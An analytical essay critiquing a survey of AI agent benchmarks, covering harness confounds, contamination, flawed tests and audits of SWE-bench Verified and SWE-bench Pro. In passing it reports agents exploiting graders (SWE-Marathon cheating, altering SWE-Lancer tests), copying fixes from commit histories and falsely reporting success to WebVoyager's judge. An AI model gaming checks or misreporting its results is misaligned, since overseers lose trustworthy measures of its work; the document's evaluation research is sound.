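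Some benchmarks also leave important instructions unwritten. SWE-bench supplies the bug report but no standard explanation of how the agent should submit its fix, so each tester invents one. τ-bench's instructions are in the prompt for its own sample agent. One of them is never to send a message and call a tool in the same turn, which suits a chat agent but not one that works by writing code. The benchmarks also record success differently, as "resolved" in SWE-bench, "success" in AppWorld and a reward of 1 in τ-bench.

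Yehudai and colleagues name Harbor and Exgentic as frameworks that try to solve this problem with a unified protocol. Harbor connects agents to tests through a command line. Bandel and colleagues complain that this forces agents designed for other interfaces to work unnaturally, which can distort their scores. The survey makes no such criticism of Exgentic, but three of its authors, including Yehudai, also wrote the paper it cites for Exgentic. They therefore have an interest in treating HAL's limits as a gap to fill. Even so, they advise anyone comparing agents across fields to start with HAL.

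### Scoring the model and the harness separately

The survey calls for varying the model and the harness separately to find out which one is responsible for a good result. Bandel and colleagues' cost figures show why this matters. On ASTA Bench, a test of scientific research, a specialised system with more than 13,000 lines of code scored 53% at $3.40 a task, while a simple general agent with 358 lines scored 44% at $0.31. Bandel and colleagues take this as evidence that general agents are cheaper to build and run.

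But the simple agent ran on GPT-5, while the specialised one used a mixture of five other models. Some of the saving may come from cheaper models, or from using them more efficiently, and some of the simple agent's score may come from GPT-5 being a better model, but the figures aren't enough to separate these effects.

The post's second comparison is better because both agents used Claude 4 Sonnet. SWE-agent, with 4,161 lines of code, scored 67% on SWE-bench Verified at about $2.50 a task. Mini SWE-agent, with 131 lines, scored 65% at $0.37 a task, solving about ten fewer of the benchmark's 500 tasks. This is good evidence that a small harness can be nearly as accurate as a large one and much cheaper. It is weaker evidence about generality, because both agents did the same kind of work, and HAL's generalist harness usually did worse than SWE-agent on similar tasks.

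Kapoor and colleagues make a similar mistake. To show how much the harness matters, they compare two agents on a web benchmark, but the agents had different models as well as different harnesses. One cost $171 to test and the other $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

Their more useful finding is that Claude models did better in one of the two web harnesses and OpenAI's models did better in the other. This makes it hard to give a model a score that doesn't depend on the harness. Suppose model A scores 60% in the first harness and 40% in the second, while model B scores 45% and 55%. Both average 50%, but a company that already uses the first harness should choose A, and one that uses the second should choose B. Testers would need to publish a result for every combination of model and harness. Ten models and five harnesses would require 50 evaluations, which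 would cost more than $22,500 at the average of over $450 that Kapoor and colleagues report for this web benchmark.

### Eight benchmarks compared

The survey's 2026 edition compares eight benchmarks along five dimensions. Seven of the benchmarks are mentioned above. The eighth, SWE-Lancer, uses paid freelance programming jobs.

| Benchmark | Interface | Metric | Environment | Data | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
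| SWE-bench Verified | Code | Unit tests | Dynamic | Hybrid | No |
| SWE-Lancer | Code | End-to-end | Dynamic | Hybrid | No |
| PaperBench | Code | End-to-end | Dynamic | Hybrid | No |
| Mind2Web | Screen | Action match | Static | Hybrid | No |
| WebArena | Screen | Mix | Dynamic | Hybrid | No |
| AppWorld | Tools | State match | Dynamic | Hybrid | No |
| τ-bench | Tools | State match | Dynamic | Hybrid | Yes |
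| GAIA | Mix | Answer match | Dynamic | Human | No |

"Data" means where the tasks came from, and "hybrid" means human work combined with other sources. "Screen" replaces the survey's term "graphical user interface", which includes images of a page and text descriptions of its elements. The safety column shows whether a benchmark explicitly includes safety constraints.

The table separates the benchmarks less well than it seems to. Three of its columns each distinguish only one benchmark: GAIA for its human-written data, Mind2Web for its static environment and τ-bench for safety. The other five benchmarks have the same entries in those columns. SWE-Lancer and PaperBench match in every column, although SWE-Lancer consists of freelance programming jobs and PaperBench tests whether agents can replicate research papers.

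The label "hybrid" is too broad to be very useful. It covers both SWE-bench Verified, which people filtered from real bug reports, and AppWorld, which is set in an invented world with 100 users. The difference matters for contamination because SWE-bench's fixes, unlike AppWorld's solutions, were public before the benchmark existed. Separate labels for real, invented and human-written tasks would be more informative.

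### What counts as dynamic?

Researchers also disagree about which environments are dynamic. Yehudai and colleagues call GAIA and SWE-bench Verified dynamic, while Froger and colleagues call GAIA and SWE-bench static. Zhu and colleagues discuss Mind2Web among "fully dynamic" benchmarks, although agents tested on it work from saved web pages.

Zhu and colleagues are wrong about Mind2Web, but the disagreement over GAIA is mostly about the meaning of "dynamic". GAIA is dynamic by the survey's definition because an agent's searches and clicks determine which page it sees next. Froger and colleagues are more interested in whether the environment changes by itself and whether the test checks anything besides the final result.

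Grouping the benchmarks by what the agent can affect would be clearer. In Mind2Web, the agent can't even affect which page it sees next. In GAIA, it chooses what to read but changes nothing on the sites it visits. In AppWorld and τ-bench, it can change a database, and in Gaia2 the environment can also change while the agent is deciding what to do. The survey's table puts GAIA and AppWorld in the same category, although only AppWorld lets an agent do lasting damage within the test.

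### Metrics and safety

The "end-to-end" label for PaperBench describes how much of a job the agent does, but not how its work is graded. PaperBench uses a rubric, a detailed checklist that can give credit for parts of a replication. SWE-Lancer has the same label, but it grades programming tasks with tests and the rest by comparing the agent's choices with those of human managers. Yehudai and colleagues complain elsewhere that too many benchmarks report only success or failure, so it is odd that their table doesn't show that PaperBench can give partial credit.

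The safety column raises a bigger problem. Only τ-bench gets a "yes", yet Yehudai and colleagues also criticise it for overlooking policy violations. Both can be true if "yes" means only that the agent is given rules, whether or not the score shows that it followed them. A reader who took "yes" to mean that τ-bench measures safety would be misled.

AppWorld, by contrast, gets a "no" for safety but arguably deserves at least a "partly", because its checks also penalise unintended changes. If the user asks the agent to delete one old playlist and it deletes every playlist, it should fail even though the old one has gone. The checks cover only some kinds of harm, since an agent could still pass after reading private messages it had no reason to open.

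The choice of benchmarks also makes safety testing look rarer than it is. The table omits TheAgentCompany and ST-WebAgentBench, which gives an agent no credit for a task if it breaks a rule. Yehudai and colleagues are still right that most benchmarks don't test safety enough, but Kapoor and colleagues provide better evidence for this than the table does. They found agents using the wrong credit card to book flights. They also point out that web benchmarks give a score of zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's card details.

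Mohammadi and colleagues avoid some of this confusion by separating what testers evaluate from how they evaluate it. The first part of their scheme covers an agent's behaviour, capabilities, reliability and safety. The second covers the form of interaction, data, scoring method, software tools and setting. Four of the five columns in the survey's table belong mainly to the second part, and the fifth, safety, belongs to the first. The table has no column for reliability, although τ-bench is known for its reliability measure, pass^k.

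One benchmark can appear in several places in Mohammadi and colleagues' scheme. They list TheAgentCompany under task completion, collaboration between agents, and compliance and privacy. They also give more attention to employers' need to ensure that an agent can see only what its user is allowed to see. A payroll clerk's agent might need to see salaries that a sales assistant's agent must never see, so the same action could be correct in one test and a violation in another.

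However, their scheme depends on accurate labels, and some are wrong. They cite WebLINX as a test of how agents cope when a web page changes during use, but it uses recorded pages, which cannot change. They also list WebArena under collaboration between agents, although its tasks are for a single agent.

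## Harder and repeatedly updated benchmarks, 2025 to 2026

Yehudai and co-authors mainly observe that agent evaluation is moving towards realistic, difficult tasks, especially long ones that usually take trained professionals, and towards "live" benchmarks, which their creators keep updating. They described both trends in March 2025, so benchmarks released since then are a fairer test of them than the survey's original examples.

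### Longer programming tasks

SWE-Lancer, which OpenAI released in early 2025, takes its tasks from Upwork, a site where companies hire freelancers. According to *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025), it has over 1,400 tasks with total payouts of $1 million, an average of roughly $700 each. The payouts indicate what somebody was willing to pay for the work, information that SWE-bench's bug reports lack.

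Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) at the data company Scale AI built *SWE-Bench Pro* to replace SWE-bench Verified, on which the best agents already scored over 70%. They objected that 161 of Verified's 500 tasks need a change of only one or two lines. The new benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, and the average fix changes 107 lines across four files.

To limit contamination, Deng and colleagues published only 731 of the tasks. They kept 858 in reserve and took the other 276 from start-ups' private code. The public tasks come from projects with "copyleft" licences, which require people who distribute modified versions to share them on the same terms. The team expects this to discourage AI companies from training on the code, but the protection seems weak because the code is still on the open web.

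People also rewrote the task descriptions and added any details the tests require, such as the exact wording of an error message. This makes the tasks fairer, but Deng and colleagues acknowledge that it may make them too prescriptive, since programmers often have to work out for themselves what a user wants.

At launch, GPT-5 scored highest on the public tasks, at 23.3%, but only 14.9% on the private ones. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public tasks and 17.8% on the private ones. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the complexity of business software. The same gap would appear if the models had seen some of the public code in training, and these scores aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

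*SWE-Marathon* (2026) continues the move towards longer tasks. An average attempt at a task uses 27.2 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and the best agents solve fewer than 30% of the tasks. But it has only 20 tasks, so each is worth five percentage points of the score. Agents also tried to cheat in 13.8% of attempts, for example by exploiting the program that checks their work.

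### Have web agents really improved?

By early 2025, some developers were reporting success rates of nearly 90% on WebVoyager. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, suspected that the benchmark was too easy. They built a simple agent that searched Google, opened a result and looked for the answer. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 tasks from the benchmark.

The team then built Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. They first checked 650 tasks from the original Mind2Web and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated recorded solutions, less than two years after its release. They kept 167 Mind2Web tasks, rewrote 24, took 34 from a related benchmark and wrote 75 new ones. The simple search agent solved only 22% of a sample of these.

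Xue and colleagues tested six agents and had at least two people judge every attempt:

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator | 61.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% |

Browser Use's score fell to 30% from the nearly 90% it had reported on WebVoyager, partly because the tasks were harder and the conditions stricter. Xue and colleagues told the agents not to use Google, although a real user probably wouldn't mind if they did.

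Marking also explains part of the gap. When Xue and colleagues ran WebVoyager's automatic judge with GPT-4o on newer agents, its verdicts matched human ones 73.9% of the time on average, down from 85.3% in the original study, largely because it accepted agents' false reports of success. Their own judge ignores those reports. It identifies the task's main requirements, selects the relevant screenshots and then decides whether the agent succeeded. Its verdicts matched human ones up to 85.7% of the time when a general-purpose model did all three steps.

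"An illusion of progress" is only half right, because three newer agents did no better than SeeAct, which dates from early 2024, but Operator scored twice as high as SeeAct. Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as a person on the tasks it completed.

### Customers who have to do something

In τ-bench, the simulated customer can only talk. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added technical support for a phone company, where the customer also has a simulated phone. The agent can change the customer's account, but it has to talk the customer through any change to the phone, such as turning off aeroplane mode.

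A program builds the tasks by combining small faults. Each fault comes with a function that causes it, the actions that fix it and a check that the phone works again. The program confirms that the combined actions solve the task and that the task stays unsolved until all of them are done. It can generate 2,285 tasks, and the benchmark uses 114 of them.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 49% on the new tasks, ahead of o4-mini at 42% and GPT-4.1 at 34%. Success rates fell by around 20 percentage points when agents had to guide a customer instead of controlling everything themselves, which is evidence that explaining a solution is a separate difficulty from finding one. The simulated customer is more reliable because the phone limits what it can do. Its error rate was 16%, compared with 40% for the customer in τ-bench's shop.

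Yehudai and colleagues say that τ²-bench addresses the limitations of τ-bench, which in their view include overlooking policy violations. This is too generous for the phone tasks, which Barres and colleagues score only by checking the final state, so an agent can break a rule along the way and still pass. τ²-bench is also realistic in a different sense from SWE-bench Pro, because the interaction is closer to real customer support but language models drafted the company's database, tools and policies.

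### Scores and recommendations

The 2026 edition recommends benchmarks according to how widely researchers use them, whether anyone maintains them and what leading developers report. The table shows how scores on six of them have changed. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Benchmark | Best score at launch | 2026 edition | Another later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 14.4% | 74.3% | – |
| SWE-bench Verified | 33.2% | About 80% | 80.9% (February 2026) |
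| SWE-bench Pro | 23.3% | About 46% | 80.3% (about May 2026) |
| OSWorld | 12.2% | – | – |
| GAIA | 15% | – | 64.8% (HAL, 2025) |
| τ-bench, airline | 35% | "High" | – |

These scores come from different harnesses, so they show the direction of change better than its exact size. For example, GPT-5's launch score on SWE-bench Pro may understate the model's ability. It never submitted a fix in 63% of its failed attempts, and Deng and colleagues' automatic judge attributed nearly all of these to trouble with tools. Some of the later rise may therefore come from better harnesses. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, avoids this problem by running every model in the same harness, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains.

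The survey's main text puts scores on SWE-bench Pro below 25%, while its appendix gives about 46%. Both figures were out of date when the survey appeared in July 2026.

Some of the recommendations are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the survey. The appendix recommends WebVoyager for agents that rely on images, although the main text cites Xue and colleagues' finding that it overstates agents' performance. The appendix also recommends τ-bench over τ²-bench because more people use it. Wide use helps developers compare a new agent with published results, but it is a poor reason to trust those results.

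### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

The survey calls SWE-bench Verified the "dominant gold standard" for coding agents. Five months earlier, OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on it, for reasons given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests load a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that used a different function name would fail.

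The flawed tasks make up about 82 of the full 500, or 16%. If none of them can be solved fairly, the highest fair score is about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. The true share could be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the tasks that o3 usually passed, where overly lenient tests would be easy to miss.

OpenAI also looked for contamination. It gave GPT-5 the tasks and their solutions, then had it probe three other models for memorised details over up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given little more than a task's ID. GPT-5 could have leaked the answers, so OpenAI used a separate model to check for this and reviewed the strongest examples by hand.

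This is convincing evidence that models had seen some of the tasks. OpenAI also concludes that higher scores no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real programming ability. The audit doesn't establish that, because OpenAI didn't estimate how many points the models gained from memory.

### SWE-bench Pro lasts eight months

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. The most common problem was that tests barely checked the requested change. One task was to let people register without an email address, but both of its tests supplied one. Another task's tests required the agent to reproduce a bug.

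OpenAI later reached a similar view. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Of the 286 tasks that an automatic filter flagged as suspicious, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 broken (27.4% of all public tasks), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Some tests were too strict or too lenient, and some task descriptions were incomplete or misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions asked for one space where the hidden test expected two.

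These figures also cast doubt on the 80.3% score. A model with that score fails about 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 that the supervised agents judged broken. The agents attributed only about 30 of those 200 to lenient tests. On at least 26 others, the model passed even though the test was too strict or the description was incomplete or misleading. It may have guessed well, remembered the fix or found it somewhere.

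The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro in mid-June 2026 because some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a paper on a scientific model, describes altering the official test environment to prevent this, so the model's score isn't directly comparable with scores from the unaltered environment.

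OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and called for new benchmarks that experienced programmers write specifically for testing models. Such tasks would lose some of the realism that made SWE-bench attractive. But a real project's tests check for the fix its developers chose, so they may reject other good fixes.

### Flaws in other benchmarks

OpenAI's findings fit a wider pattern. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind *Evolutionary Perspectives*, examined ten popular benchmarks. They checked whether an agent needs the relevant skill to complete each task, and whether the scoring rule correctly recognises success. Seven benchmarks had flaws on the first point and seven on the second.

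An agent that did nothing scored 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks, beating an agent based on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. Some customers ask for things that the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the correct response leaves the database unchanged. The benchmark checks the database's final state, so an agent that does nothing gets the same credit on these tasks as one that understands the rules and refuses.

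On SWE-Lancer, an agent could score 100% without completing any task. In *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, a talk on the same research, Zhu says this was possible because agents could change the tests. Zhu also lists outdated reference solutions in OSWorld. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that agents passed 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with incorrect fixes. OpenAI's audit of failed tasks was likely to miss the lenient tests that accepted these fixes.

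Yehudai and colleagues cite this research when they call for better checks on scoring, but they recommend τ-bench, SWE-Lancer and OSWorld without mentioning these flaws. A warning would have helped readers choosing a benchmark more than another example of benchmarks becoming more realistic.

### New versions and fresh tasks

The survey's live benchmarks, the function-calling leaderboard BFCL and the SWE-bench family, are updated through new versions. Yehudai and colleagues explain in the 2025 edition that BFCL's second version added tools from organisations and its third added conversations with several turns. Such updates can correct mistakes and test new skills, but each version is still a fixed set of tasks that can become contaminated or saturated like the last. SWE-bench Pro came out 13 months after SWE-bench Verified, and the best score on Pro's public tasks passed 80% within 13 months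 of its release.

Other benchmarks continually add new tasks. SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live collect recent GitHub issues, so testers can choose tasks that are newer than a model's training data. In FutureX, agents predict events that haven't happened yet, so no training data can contain the answers. These are better examples of live benchmarks than those in the survey. They protect against memorised answers but not against bad tests, and a team that adds tasks every month has less time to check each one.

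Fresh tasks also make it harder to compare scores over time. If one agent scores 50% on March's tasks and another scores 55% on June's, the second agent may be better or June's tasks may be easier. The choice of tasks can also change how agents rank. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with another benchmark in its ranking, the score of OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76, and Codex overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8.

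Zhu and colleagues recommend freezing the environment when a benchmark is released and avoiding websites that change. Xue and colleagues instead use live websites, and promise to replace tasks that stop working with others of similar difficulty. Freezing the tasks helps researchers measure progress over several years, but a company that needs to know whether an agent works today is better served by live sites. Testers who use live sites can still make some comparison over time by running older agents on the new tasks, as long as the older models are still available.

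### Do realistic benchmarks predict real work?

Even a benchmark with sound tasks may be a poor guide to how useful an agent is at work. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that SWE-bench Pro mainly tests fixing or extending existing code. It leaves out designing systems, reviewing other people's code and writing documentation, which are also part of a programmer's job.

A patch can also pass every automatic test and still be insecure or hard for other programmers to maintain. Deng and colleagues suggest that future benchmarks should score security and maintainability too, perhaps by having people review the code.

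GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, comes closer to how an employer would judge the work. Experts in each field write its tasks privately, and trained reviewers grade each solution as a whole. OpenAI acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources, so regularly adding new tasks would be hard.
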